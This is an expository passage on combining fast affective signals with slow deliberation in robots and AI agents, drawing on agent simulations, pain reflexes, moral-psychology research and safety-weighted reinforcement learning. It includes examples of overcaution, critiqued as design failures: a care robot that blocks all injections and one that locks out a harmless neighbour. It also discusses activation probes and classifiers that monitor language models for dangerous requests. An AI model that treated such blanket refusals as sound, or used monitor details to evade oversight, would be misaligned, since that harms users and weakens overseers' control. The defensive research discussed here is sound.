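This arithmetic doesn't require emotion. The robot needs a probability and two costs, and its designers could write the costs into a table. But the costs are still value judgements, so recognising children very quickly is not enough to determine when the robot should stop.

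### Affective agents against planners

Scheutz and his colleagues have tried to measure what affect contributes in simulations of simple agents. *Affective versus Deliberative Agent Control* (Scheutz and Logan, 2001) compared agents that had simple affective states with agents that planned their routes to food. *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (Scheutz, 2004) summarises this comparison and two later ones. Affective control did much better than planning in several foraging, survival and object-collection tasks, although the planners were far more sophisticated and could search for efficient routes, correct errors while following a plan, and manage several goals.

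The result held in environments with little or no structure, where a plan has little to exploit. It also depended on counting the cost of deliberation. Scheutz makes this cost part of a general method for measuring the usefulness of an affective state:

1. Define the state by the parts an agent needs to have it. For example, simple hunger needs an energy sensor and a controller that makes food more attractive as energy falls.
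2. Build agents with this state for a particular task and choose a measure of performance.
3. Run the agents with many different settings and in many environments, then do the same with agents that lack the state.
4. Compare how well the two kinds of agent perform relative to what they cost to run.

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz later expresses the comparison as performance divided by cost. The cost includes maintaining the agent's components, running its processes, and basic operations such as starting or interrupting a process. His example is a chess program that searches many moves ahead, which may win more games than an emotional player but fewer per unit of computation.

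This ratio makes sense for animals, which have to find the energy to run their brains, but it is a poor guide for a moral machine. Suppose a planner prevents 95 of 100 scalds using 10 units of computation, and an alarm prevents 80 using 1. The planner scores 9.5 and the alarm scores 80, yet 15 more children get burned with the alarm. The waiting-cost rule avoids this problem because it compares losses by subtraction. If a scald is much worse than the extra computation, the rule favors the planner unless it is too slow.

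Scheutz acknowledges that most of the published comparisons used a single overall cost figure instead of separating the three kinds of cost, so they can't show exactly which part of deliberation cost too much. But very simple planning gave no advantage even in overall performance, so dividing by cost doesn't explain the whole result.

### What hunger added to a reflex

An experiment on hunger shows more clearly what affect contributed. Scheutz and Sloman (2001), in *Affect and Agent Control*, put agents in a simulated field where food appeared at random and touching a dangerous object or another agent was fatal. Reactive agents always headed for food. "Hungry" agents were more attracted to food when their energy was low and tended to avoid it otherwise. Each group started with five agents, which could reproduce. The table gives the number alive after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

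| Dangerous objects | Reactive agents alone | Hungry agents alone | Reactive agents in a mixed field | Hungry agents in a mixed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 20 still and 20 moving | 11.6 | 15.4 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 50 still and 50 moving | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Agents that could get hungry did better than purely reactive ones because they spread out when they had eaten enough, so their offspring faced less competition. Speed does not explain the advantage, since both kinds of agent had the same alarm, a reflex that moved them away from anything they touched except food. When Scheutz and Sloman removed reproduction, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better. The advantage of hunger also shrank when food was scarce, because waiting to get hungry was then a bad strategy.

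In Scheutz's *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, the touch alarm again triggers a reflex the agent cannot control. The alarm also sends a signal to a small neural network, whose activity fades gradually and can change how strongly the agent avoids obstacles or other agents. The reflex handles the immediate danger, while the "fear" makes the agent more cautious for a while afterwards. A home robot could use the same arrangement to stop for a child, the only step that has to be fast, and then drive more slowly for the next ten minutes.

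The evidence for other emotions is weaker. In the 2004 paper, Scheutz gave some agents an "anger" controller that made them more likely to fight after other agents had touched them. Averaged over 40 runs at the best settings, more agents survived with this controller than without it, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p < 0.09). Survival is also the wrong measure for a care robot, which should not become more aggressive when people bump into it.

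In a task that involved conflicts over food, the agents that Scheutz calls rational outperformed all the others, including some with states resembling anxiety or a tendency to seek conflict. The rational agents kept a tally of how often they had won or lost conflicts and used it to decide who should get the next item. They did not need an emotion to use the tally. This experiment is the closest of these to a moral problem, because the tally was a simple way to share food fairly.

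### A mood as a cheap estimate

Scheutz also proposes a way for affect to help an agent that cannot calculate its chances. His example is a robot that has to decide whether to ask for directions again, without knowing that the room is too noisy for its speech recognition. The robot has two mood variables between 0 and 1, *P* for positive affect and *N* for negative affect. It estimates the usefulness of another attempt as:

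usefulness = (1 + *P*² − *N*²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

Each failure raises *N* by a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to 1. Suppose the robot starts with *P* and *N* at 0, assumes a 50% chance of success, values the directions at 10, and counts each attempt as a loss of 2. If each failure closes half the distance, the robot gives up after 3 failures. If it closes a fifth, the robot gives up after 7, and if it closes a twentieth, after 30. These figures ignore the gradual decay of *N*, which later allows the robot to try again.

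The mood saves the robot from working out why it keeps failing. Scheutz calls such mechanisms a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for better information. But the variables combine successes and failures from different activities, so a robot that had dropped a spoon and failed to open a jar would become less willing to ask for directions. A separate tally for each activity would avoid this and probably need few extra resources.

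He also suggests that an agent could choose its method according to the time available. With enough time, it would calculate which action has the highest expected value. When time or computing power is short, it would rely on affect and accept an action that is good enough. Our kitchen example supports using some quick method, but that method could be a compiled rule instead of affect.

Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, warns against giving simple states emotional names without explaining what they share with human emotions. His example in the 2004 paper is a state triggered by loud noises and labelled "surprise". "Startle" would be more accurate, since surprise involves a failed expectation. Calling the robot's kitchen alarm "fear" could easily be the same mistake, because the name suggests much more than a rule for braking.

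### Robots with a pain reflex

Some engineers have built fast reflexes into physical robots. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, designed a controller that interprets contact as pain and moves the robot away. Although the title refers to feeling pain, they explain that they model the signals that can lead to pain, not the emotional experience.

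They imagine a 2-centimetre layer of artificial tissue filled with artificial nerve cells. The deeper an object presses, the more cells fire. Separate signals represent how fast the object is pressing in, how much stress it causes, and how often contact has recurred. The controller then sorts the contact into one of four classes:

| Class | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| No pain | Continues its task and compensates for the contact |
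| Light pain | Retracts smoothly, then returns |
| Moderate pain | Retracts quickly and farther, then returns more slowly |
| Severe pain | Abandons the task, supports its own weight and waits for human help |

Greater stress makes the arm retract farther, and repeated contact makes it stiffer. The arm must recover completely before returning to normal operation, so it does not switch back and forth between classes when the pressure varies slightly. The reflex therefore has some of the persistence that Winfield's dithering robot lacked.

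Kuehn and Haddadin tested the controller on a KUKA robot arm with a sensor at its tip. When someone pressed the sensor with a finger, the arm produced the expected response for each class. When they lightly touched the sensor with a plastic cup of freshly boiled water, the arm moved each joint by 5 degrees, which was enough to avoid further contact, and waited four seconds.

The experiment shows that a robot can turn contact into a graded protective response, but Kuehn and Haddadin don't report a reaction time or compare the reflex with a planner. The temperature signal was slower than the pressure signal. Kuehn and Haddadin mainly wanted to protect the robot, although they expect better reflexes to make collisions safer for people too.

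In the kitchen, this reflex would respond only after contact, the usual limitation of a somatic layer. To protect people, it would need a camera or distance sensor to detect danger before contact, and a check on where the arm will move, because jerking away from a hot handle could throw the water at someone.

Later work has focused on making such systems practical. NTU Singapore (2020) reported a robotic system that recognises pain with minimal wiring and circuits. Its researchers considered the complexity and fragility of systems with many sensors a major barrier to wider use. *A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception* (2025), from a group led by City University of Hong Kong, describes a skin with local reflexes. When pressure passes a pain threshold, the skin sends a signal directly to the motors without waiting for the central processor. It also detects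 its own injuries and is made of modules that can be replaced quickly.

These reflexes, like a bumper switch that stops a robot's wheels, mark contact as bad but don't necessarily change what the robot notices or learns. Kuehn and Haddadin's arm would reach for the same hot cup again after four seconds if its task required it. An affective layer that learned from the contact might prevent the second reach, but it would not make the first withdrawal faster.

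### Cheap probes in language models

For a language model, the main drawback of deliberation is often the computation it requires. A company can use a second model to judge whether each request is dangerous, but doing this for millions of harmless requests is expensive. An activation probe is a detector that needs much less computation. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the text resembles the dangerous examples in the probe's training data.

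In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used synthetic examples to train several kinds of probe to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes also worked well on real-world data unlike those examples. They were about as accurate as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same task, and used about a millionth of the computation.

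This saving is plausible because the probe reuses computation the monitored model has already done. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A simple probe on 8,000 of the model's internal numbers adds about 16,000. The probe would lose this advantage if it had to start from the raw text, or if the company could not access the model's internal activity.

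McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with medium-sized models, so comparable accuracy does not mean that a probe can replace the best available judgement. They suggest using the probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more expensive model. This works for the same reason as following a smoke alarm with a check in the kitchen. When dangerous requests are rare, most alarms will be false, but a careful second look adds little computation overall if only a small share of requests need one.

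Two studies from 2026 support this arrangement in commercial systems. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined probes with other classifiers and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that needed more computation. Their system used 40 times less computation than a baseline that examined every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 5 exchanges in 10,000. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were dangerous and the system always caught it, four out of five refusals would still be mistakes.

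Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that existing probes became unreliable when used on long texts instead of short ones. New designs helped, but the probes also needed training on a wide range of prompts. Pairing a probe with a language model that checked its results again gave the best balance of accuracy and computing time. A home robot might have a similar problem if its engineers trained a probe on brief requests and the client mentioned the missed dose halfway through an hour-long conversation.

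Probes, like the emotion vectors in Claude, use directions in a model's internal activity. But a probe can detect a high-stakes request without any signal for fear, and developers can choose its target and set its threshold directly. They can also measure its false-alarm rate on labelled conversations, which is harder for the "afraid" vector because it also responds to frightened characters in stories.

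A high-stakes score is also different from valence. A request to hide a missed dose of heart medication and a request for help during a heart attack might both score highly, but the robot should be wary of the first and respond to the second at once. A high score is a good reason to examine a request more carefully, but the robot needs more information to decide whether to help.

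## What a fast signal can represent and what it cannot

A signal is usually fast because it uses little information about the situation. The home-care robot's distance sensor measures how far away something is and how quickly it is approaching, but it cannot tell a child from a dog. An affective layer may use a few more features, but recognising each one takes time. A probe in a language model partly avoids this trade-off because the model has already processed the whole conversation, but the probe still reduces the result to a single score.

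A simple signal can safely leave out details that don't change the right response. For example, a robot should stop for a child whatever colour her coat is. But many moral decisions depend on details that a simple signal leaves out.

### One stimulus, two representations

One solution is to keep both a simple and a detailed representation of the same thing. *Emotion-Based Agents*, a 1998 paper by Rodrigo Ventura and Carlos Pinto-Ferreira, proposes an agent that processes each stimulus in two ways at once, one for urgent reactions and the other for recognition and reasoning. The simple representation, or perceptual image, is a short list of features such as size, colour and speed. The detailed one, or cognitive image, contains enough to reconstruct the original fairly well. The agent stores both, along with a "desirability vector" that marks the stimulus as good, bad or dangerous.

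When the agent encounters something new, it goes through these steps:

1. It extracts both images in parallel.
2. The perceptual image produces an immediate evaluation, so the agent can react at once if necessary.
3. The agent compares the perceptual image with those in its memory and picks out the closest matches.
4. It compares the cognitive image only with the memories it picked out. The best match brings back the stored evaluation.

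The agent therefore uses the simple image as an index to the rich ones, so it doesn't have to make a slow, detailed comparison with everything it remembers.

A year later, in a follow-up also called *Emotion-based Agents*, Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira (1999) tested the design on 16-by-16-pixel pictures of faces. The perceptual image consisted of the counts of red, green and non-blank pixels. Green counted as good and red as bad. The agent first accepted a smiling face with some green pixels, and the outcome was good. It then accepted a similar face in plain black, which it would have ignored without its memory of the first. It also accepted a similar face with red eyes, because the detailed match overrode the immediate evaluation. It rejected an unfamiliar face with red pixels.

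The three counts alone could not have produced these results, because a smile and a frown with the same number of pixels of each colour have identical perceptual images. The two researchers also simulated the Iowa card game, and the complete agent preferred the good decks. When they blocked its detailed memories so that only the perceptual layer guided its choices, it preferred the bad decks, much as Damasio's patients did.

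A poor index can also keep the slower process from finding the right memory. Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira later measured this with artificial data in *Indexing by Metric Adaptation and Representation Upgrade in an Emotion-based Agent Model*. They ranked 100 stored items by how closely their simple images matched that of a new item, then checked where the best detailed match ranked. On average it was about 11th, and at worst 92nd. After an algorithm adjusted the weight of each simple feature, the best match was almost always first and never lower than second.

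The adjustment worked well because the simple images contained all the relevant features, along with some random noise. When the simple images lacked features that the rich images had, the results got much worse. A home robot that indexed its memories only by size and speed might respond to the running child by recalling last week's encounter with a dog instead of the near miss with the pan.

### Cached and computed values

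A memory of how a similar situation turned out doesn't explain why it turned out that way. Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira (2004), in *Generating and Refining Causal Models for an Emotion-based Agent*, therefore proposed a model that predicts the relevant consequences of the agent's actions, which gives the agent a second way to evaluate an action.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman uses the same distinction to explain moral judgement. In reinforcement learning, Cushman (2013) writes, a "model-free" system stores a value for each action in each kind of situation. It updates this cached value after every outcome:

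new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

For example, an agent that expected a reward of 1.3 from an action and received 2.0 might raise the action's value to 1.5. It doesn't have to remember earlier outcomes or know how the action produced the reward. An action can also gain value because it leads to another action that already has value, so the agent can learn a long sequence of good actions without representing where the sequence ends.

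A "model-based" system instead represents what each action leads to and calculates the value of the results. This can take much longer. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to consider.

Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed them until they lost interest in eating. Under some conditions, the rats still pressed the lever afterwards. The cached value of pressing had not changed, although the rats no longer wanted the food. Similarly, a home robot might keep offering a client's morning tablet after a doctor had stopped it, because years of good outcomes had given that action a high cached value. A robot that computed the value from a model could stop as soon as it learned that the tablet was now dangerous.

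Cushman prefers this distinction to Greene's contrast between emotion and calculation, because both systems need values and both process information. Wanting to save five people from a trolley requires caring about their lives as well as counting them, and refusing to push a man off a footbridge requires recognising what kind of act it is. On Cushman's account, pushing people has a negative cached value because it has usually ended badly, whereas flipping a switch has no such history.

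Cached values can depend on context, so swinging a hammer at a nail can have a positive value and swinging it at a shin a negative one. They can also apply to abstract acts, such as adopting the goal of harming someone. But they mostly apply to what an agent does rather than what it fails to do, which may be one reason people condemn harmful actions more than harmful omissions. A robot that relied on them might have a strong signal against giving the wrong tablet but none against forgetting to give the right one.

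In *Models of morality* (2013), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett adds a third system, whose "Pavlovian" responses make people hold back when they expect something bad. These responses can also interfere with reasoning, because a person who imagines a bad outcome may stop thinking about what comes after it. Crockett calls this pruning and uses it to explain why people object more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect.

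Suppose each life counts as 1 and pruning halves the weight of everything on a branch that contains a death. If diverting the trolley saves five people and kills one on a side track, the death is on a separate branch, so the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If dropping a man onto the track stops the trolley and saves the five, his death and the rescue are on the same branch, so the total is (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. Without pruning, both totals would be 4. A fast signal could therefore distort the calculations that are supposed to correct it.

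### Aversion to harmless acts

If people have cached values for harmful acts, they should feel some aversion even when they know an act is harmless. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating murder* by asking volunteers to pretend to hurt someone. The volunteers struck an experimenter's false shin with a hammer, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that the act would cause no harm.

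A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but harmless-looking movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured changes in the resistance of the volunteers' blood vessels, which rises when stress constricts the vessels.

| Group | Average rise in resistance before the act |
|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 |
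| Watched pretend harm | 34 |
| Performed harmless-looking acts | 29 |

Imagining an injured victim should also have affected the people who watched, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Physical effort doesn't explain it either, because the third group made similar movements. The acts themselves seem to have triggered a response that knowing the consequences did not stop.

The result is only suggestive. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the 108 volunteers from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment or measurements, and responses varied widely within each group. Volunteers who performed the acts reported no more negative feeling than those who watched. Some of the stress may have come from the awkwardness of being asked to point a gun at a stranger.

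Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) provide further support with questionnaires designed to separate aversion to an act from concern for its victim. They asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, which involves the act without the harm, or to see a football player break his leg, which involves the harm without the act. Aversion to the act strongly predicted whether people rejected sacrificing one person to save several, while aversion to the harm predicted this weakly or not at all.

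Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong. A nurse may hate giving injections and still believe she should give them. The theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, but Ayars finds little evidence that they do. Cushman had left future researchers to test the odd prediction that people will condemn pushing someone with the hands more than pushing with the buttocks, even if the force and contact are the same.

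A later experiment partly addresses the lack of evidence about learning. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues had 130 people each make 125 decisions about a runaway wagon. Participants could send it towards a colleague or towards a city's water supply, but a faulty computer reversed their choice 30% of the time. People relying on cached values alone would repeat a choice that ended well even if it did so only because of the fault, while people using a model would take the fault into account.

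When the computer worked, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it failed, the outcome made no difference to how often they repeated their choice. This pattern falls between the two predictions, and the researchers conclude that people use both kinds of learning. But the effects were small, and they concerned whether people followed a rule or weighed costs and benefits, not whether people found a physical act aversive.

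### A nurse's injection

A visiting nurse gives the robot's client an injection, and the client winces. An injection and an assault can share the features "sharp object, skin, distress". Suppose that 30% of the cases with these features are harmful, with a value of −100 each, and 70% are beneficial, with a value of +20. The cached average is:

0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 20 = −16

The average is negative, so a robot that relied on it would block every case, including the injections the client needs.

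| What the robot does | Average value per case |
|---|---|
| Allows every case | −16 |
| Blocks every case | 0 |
| Blocks only the harmful cases | 14, less the cost of delay |

Telling the cases apart is worthwhile only if the robot is reasonably accurate and loses less than 14 per case to the delay. If it correctly identifies 90% of each kind, it earns 9.6 per case before subtracting the loss from delay. If it identifies less than about 68%, it would do better to block everything.

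The fast signal can also make the opposite error. If only 10% of the cases were harmful, the average would be +8 and the robot would allow them all, including the assaults. The signal switches from blocking every case to allowing every case when the harmful share falls below one in six, even though no individual case has become safer.

Pruning would cause a different problem. The pain of the needle comes before the benefit, so a planner that stopped searching at the first bad outcome would never consider the client's recovery.

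Better features could solve much of this without slow reasoning. Suppose the robot also checks the client's calendar for a nurse's visit, and finds one in 65 of the 70 beneficial cases and 2 of the 30 harmful ones. The cached average is then about +16 for scheduled visits and −82 for the rest. If the robot allows only the scheduled ones, it averages 11 per case out of a possible 14. But it would block a neighbour giving the client an emergency injection for an allergic reaction, and allow a scheduled nurse to inject the wrong drug.

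### What a simple signal misses

The calendar helps because a scheduled visit usually means that the client has agreed to treatment. Some things that matter morally have no reliable visible sign:

- Intention depends partly on what a person believes. Cushman (2015) uses the example of poison. If someone serves a harmless substance, whether they thought it was poison separates an attempted murder from a benign act, though the two may look identical.
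- Consent can make the same injection either treatment or assault. The client may also withdraw it in the middle of a procedure, or agree without understanding what the drug does.
- A promise depends on the past. If the robot promised the daughter last month that it would report missed doses, nothing in today's conversation with the client may reveal this.
- Distant or statistical victims may produce no signal at all. Cushman and Gray's group point out that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb lacks the features that people associate with a victim's distress.

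Statistical harm could be particularly easy for a robot to overlook. Suppose a software update slightly delays medicine reminders in 100,000 homes and gives each client an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a heart tablet on any given day. Clients would miss about ten more tablets a day in total, but the robot in almost every home would detect nothing wrong.

People also tend to judge an action more leniently when harm is a by-product than when the action causes it directly. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* found this in two preregistered replications, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and one with 314 Americans online. The difference was about half a standard deviation. A fast signal that copies human reactions might therefore copy this leniency.

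A fast signal could respond to any of these things if another process had recognised them first. For example, a robot with a strong cached value against breaking promises would first have to recognise that telling the daughter nothing would break one. Learned networks can do some of this recognition quickly, as when Claude's "afraid" vector responded to the size of a Tylenol dose. What a fast signal can represent therefore depends heavily on the system that supplies its features.

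### What affect can detect

Rules are also limited to the features somebody chose to include. An affective layer that learns from experience may pick up patterns that nobody has described. For example, the client might speak a little more slowly, leave her tea unfinished and take longer to stand up. None of these would justify calling a doctor, and a rule that required a clear symptom would not be triggered.

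Suppose the chance that she is seriously ill today is 1 in 1,000, and each of ten such signs is twice as likely if she is ill as if she isn't. One sign raises the chance to only about 0.2%. All ten together multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the chance to about 51%. This assumes the signs are independent, but they may not be, since a bad night's sleep could cause several of them. A learned signal could account for such connections and become stronger as the signs accumulated, even if no one could explain exactly why.

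Cached values also summarise much experience and require little computation to use. Cushman compares them to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the simple rules that tend to produce the most welfare. An aversion to lying may be wrong in a particular case and still lead to better results overall than estimating the consequences of every lie.

This advantage is greatest when the agent's model is unreliable. If the client gives the robot a clever but false argument that her daughter would prefer not to know about missed doses, a planner might accept it and predict that lying will do no harm. The argument would not change a cached aversion to deception, so the same insensitivity that kept the rats pressing the lever could make the robot harder to manipulate.

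### How a fast signal can learn prejudice

An agent that learns from a few cases has to apply what it learned to similar cases. Similarity can be misleading, especially when the agent judges people. Wallach and colleagues warned that a LIDA agent's negative feelings might attach to people outside its own group. One of Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira's 1999 programs contains a mechanism that could produce this effect, although they did not design it to study prejudice.

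In that program, each stimulus is a point on a plane, and the agent marks it as good or bad. When it recalls a similar point, it calculates:

response = λ × current signal + (1 − λ) × similarity × stored mark

Similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as points get farther apart. The constant λ sets how much weight the current signal has relative to past marks. Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira showed the agent a new point that was mildly good but close to one it had marked as very bad. When λ was 0.3, the agent judged the new point good. When λ was 0.05, the agent judged it bad, because the current signal contributed 0.02 to the good side and the old mark contributed 0.43 to the bad side. Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira compare this to superstition.

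Suppose that a tall man in a hooded jacket once pushed the robot's client. If the robot's fast layer represents visitors by height, clothing and speed, it may also respond negatively to a tall neighbour in a hooded jacket who is only bringing her soup.

The prejudice could then prevent its own correction. With a stored mark of −0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten harmless visits from men like the neighbour would reduce the mark to about −0.28. But if the robot refuses to open the door, it learns nothing and the mark stays at −0.8. If the neighbour gets angry at being turned away, the robot may treat his anger as confirmation.

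Telling the robot that the neighbour is harmless would not necessarily help, because a new fact doesn't directly change a cached value. The robot needs new experience, which people could provide by supervising visits it would otherwise prevent. Crockett describes another method: the model-based system simulates outcomes and uses them to retrain the cached values. The robot could simulate hundreds of ordinary visits without risk to anyone. But if it had built its model of tall visitors from the one bad encounter, the simulations would reinforce the prejudice.

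In the indexing experiments, the algorithm reduced the weight of irrelevant features to zero, as the robot should do with height and hoods. But Ventura and Pinto-Ferreira found that this worked only when the simple representation could match the rich one closely. If it lacked important features, the irrelevant ones could keep some influence. A robot whose fast layer cannot represent a visitor's behavior may therefore keep relying on his appearance. Engineers could address this by adding a more relevant feature, such as whether he is threatening anyone.

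Even then, their algorithm only makes the simple representation agree with the rich one. If the rich representation also groups visitors by appearance, reweighting will preserve the prejudice. Engineers would need to test whether the robot responds differently to visitors who behave the same way but look different.

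## Ways of joining the two layers, and how each fails

How much harm a prejudiced fast signal does depends on what it controls. If the robot's negative response to tall men in hooded jackets locks the front door, the neighbour stays outside with his soup. If it only makes the robot take a second look, he gets in. Designers have found at least five ways to join a fast process to a slow one:

- The fast process interrupts the slow one or vetoes its choice.
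- The fast process adds a bias to the value of each option.
- The fast process sets how much deliberation takes place.
- One process trains the other.
- A fixed evaluator scores the plans that a learned planner comes up with.

A robot could use several of these at once.

### Interrupts and vetoes

In the simplest arrangement, the fast process takes control, or blocks an action, whenever its signal crosses a threshold. LIDA's alarm route takes control this way. The slow process regains control when the signal falls back below the threshold.

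This rule can make a robot oscillate. Suppose the home robot stops whenever the child is within a metre and moves whenever she is farther away. If she sits about a metre from its path and rocks back and forth, the robot will keep stopping and starting, and each jolt may spill water. Engineers usually fix this with two thresholds. The robot might stop at 1 metre but not start again until the child has been at least 1.5 metres away for three seconds.

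Making the alarm harder to switch off increases the risk of lockout. If the child settles in the doorway with a toy, the robot may stand there holding boiling water for half an hour. Arkin deliberately built a lockout into his guilt variable, which can disable every weapon until an operator steps in. A home robot needs a narrower veto that blocks any movement bringing the pan closer to the child but still lets the planner put the pan back on the stove.

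Alarms can also keep the planner from finishing a deliberation. Suppose false alarms come at random, on average once every ten seconds, and each one makes the planner start again. A deliberation that needs 30 seconds would finish without interruption only about 5% of the time and would take more than three minutes on average, including restarts. The planner should therefore save its progress when an alarm goes off.

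The designer must also decide whether the planner can cancel an alarm. If it can, it will cancel a true alarm when it has misclassified the child as a dog, but if it can't, the agent must complete its response to every false alarm. One compromise is to let the planner cancel an alarm only when a separate sensor also detects that the path is clear.

### Adding fear to the value of each option

An affective signal can also influence a decision without taking it over. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built simulated agents with two learners. One learns how good each action is, counting rewards and punishments together. The other is a Pavlovian fear system, which learns how much pain to expect in each situation and pushes the agent to withdraw. The agent combines them like this:

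score for withdrawing = (1 − ω) × learned value + ω × expected pain

score for any other action = (1 − ω) × learned value

The weight ω runs from 0 to 1, and the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. Suppose the home robot has learned a value of 0.6 for carrying on and 0.2 for backing away, and predicts pain of 0.5. When ω is 0.1, carrying on scores 0.54 and backing away scores 0.23. When ω is 0.5, the scores are 0.30 and 0.35, so the robot will probably back away. The two scores are equal when ω is about 0.44.

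Mahajan and colleagues' agent sets the weight ω according to how far outcomes have differed from its predictions. It multiplies a running average of these differences by a constant and caps the result at 1. It should therefore be cautious while its surroundings are unpredictable and less so as it learns.

The test used a grid where reaching the goal added 1 point and stepping on a painful square subtracted 0.1. One move in ten went sideways by accident. Over 1,000 attempts, safety was measured by total pain and learning speed by total steps.

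| Weight on fear | Pain while learning | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | More than at 0.5 | Fewer than at 0.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Least of the three fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | Poor result | Poor result |
| Set by surprise | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

An agent with a weight of 0.9 was so fearful that it lost track of the goal, and it kept running into painful squares as it wandered. The flexible weight settled at about 0.42 because the accidental moves kept producing surprises.

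Mahajan and colleagues helped the flexible agent by searching for the best constants in each environment and by training it beforehand in the same grid to teach it which moves counted as withdrawal. They claim only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and efficiency. They also say that a single learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, so they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

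For a care robot, the more worrying problem is that surprise comes too late. The simulated agent began with an average surprise of zero, so it had no caution until something unexpected happened. A robot that has crossed the same quiet kitchen a thousand times would also give fear very little weight when a child runs in. Uncertainty about what usually happens is a poor guide to rare dangers, so a designer would probably want to set a minimum weight for fear.

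A constant bias can also stop an agent from learning how valuable a painful route is. In a T-shaped maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1, but only through painful squares with penalties totaling at least 0.5. Agents without fear chose the two arms about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the value of the larger reward spread less and less to the squares leading up to it, and the agents took the smaller one. A fearful home robot could similarly undervalue the benefit of the client's painful injections.

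Some evidence suggests that people adjust their fear as the flexible agent does. Mahajan and colleagues had 28 people touch virtual jellyfish or withdraw from them to avoid electric shocks. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the shocks were at first unavoidable half the time, but later the right response prevented most of them. A model with a flexible fear weight fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. But simpler measures of the bias showed no significant effect, and uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so practice or boredom could have contributed. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* supports the general idea with a different arbitration rule. It reports that people had a stronger Pavlovian bias towards acting when they had less control over rewards.

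A weighted sum also allows a large enough reward to outweigh any fear. When ω is 0.42 in the robot example, backing away scores about 0.33, so the robot will favour carrying on if it values doing so above about 0.56. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, suggest that agents may be able to trade some harms against rewards but should treat others, such as severe injury, as fixed limits. The robot should treat scalding a child as a fixed limit, but a bias would suit smaller risks, such as splashing the floor.

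### Learning what not to do

The MaxPain algorithm, which Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour introduced in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), uses separate learners for reward and punishment. One learns how to get the most reward, and the other learns how much pain the agent would suffer if it made the worst possible moves. The agent then chooses its moves by combining what both have learned, with predicted pain counting against a move.

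Learning about the worst available moves lets an agent detect danger before reaching it. Suppose that touching a hot stove gives a reward of −1 and moving away gives 0. An ordinary learner gives a value of 0 to standing next to the stove, because it values each position by the best move from there. MaxPain's punishment learner uses the worst move instead, so it gives that position −1. If each extra step keeps 90% of the value, the position one step farther away gets −0.9 and the next gets −0.81. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, likewise found that punishments spread effectively in two simple simulated environments only when the learning rule leaned towards the worst case.

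Elfwing and Seymour report that MaxPain made early exploration much safer in standard tests. Mahajan and Seymour stress in their review that a separate memory for punishment also has a lasting benefit, because later rewards can't overwrite it, however large they are. If the home robot nearly scalds a child, its memory of that danger should remain even after it successfully makes a thousand cups of tea.

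The weakness of worst-case learning is that the warning can spread too far. Mahajan and Seymour describe a milder rule in which a designer chooses the degree of pessimism, β:

value of a position = (1 − β) × value of the best move + β × value of the worst move

When β is 0.3, standing next to the stove has a value of −0.3 instead of −1. Psychologists have used a very pessimistic version to model anxiety, in which people fear situations that are far from any threat. A robot that used this version might refuse to enter the kitchen.

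MaxPain and its early successors kept their reward and punishment learners separate until the agent had to choose an action. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) argues that this separation prevents lessons about safety from influencing what the reward learner learns. In the paper's version, each learner takes the other's preferences as its starting point. In simplified form, the agent multiplies the two sets of preferences instead of averaging them.

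Suppose the punishment learner gives carrying on a probability of 10% and stopping 90%, while the reward learner gives carrying on 75% and stopping 25%. Averaging the two gives carrying on a probability of 42.5%. Multiplying the probabilities for each option gives carrying on odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Multiplication therefore gives a strong objection more weight, and as the punishment learner's probability for carrying on approaches zero, its bias becomes almost a veto.

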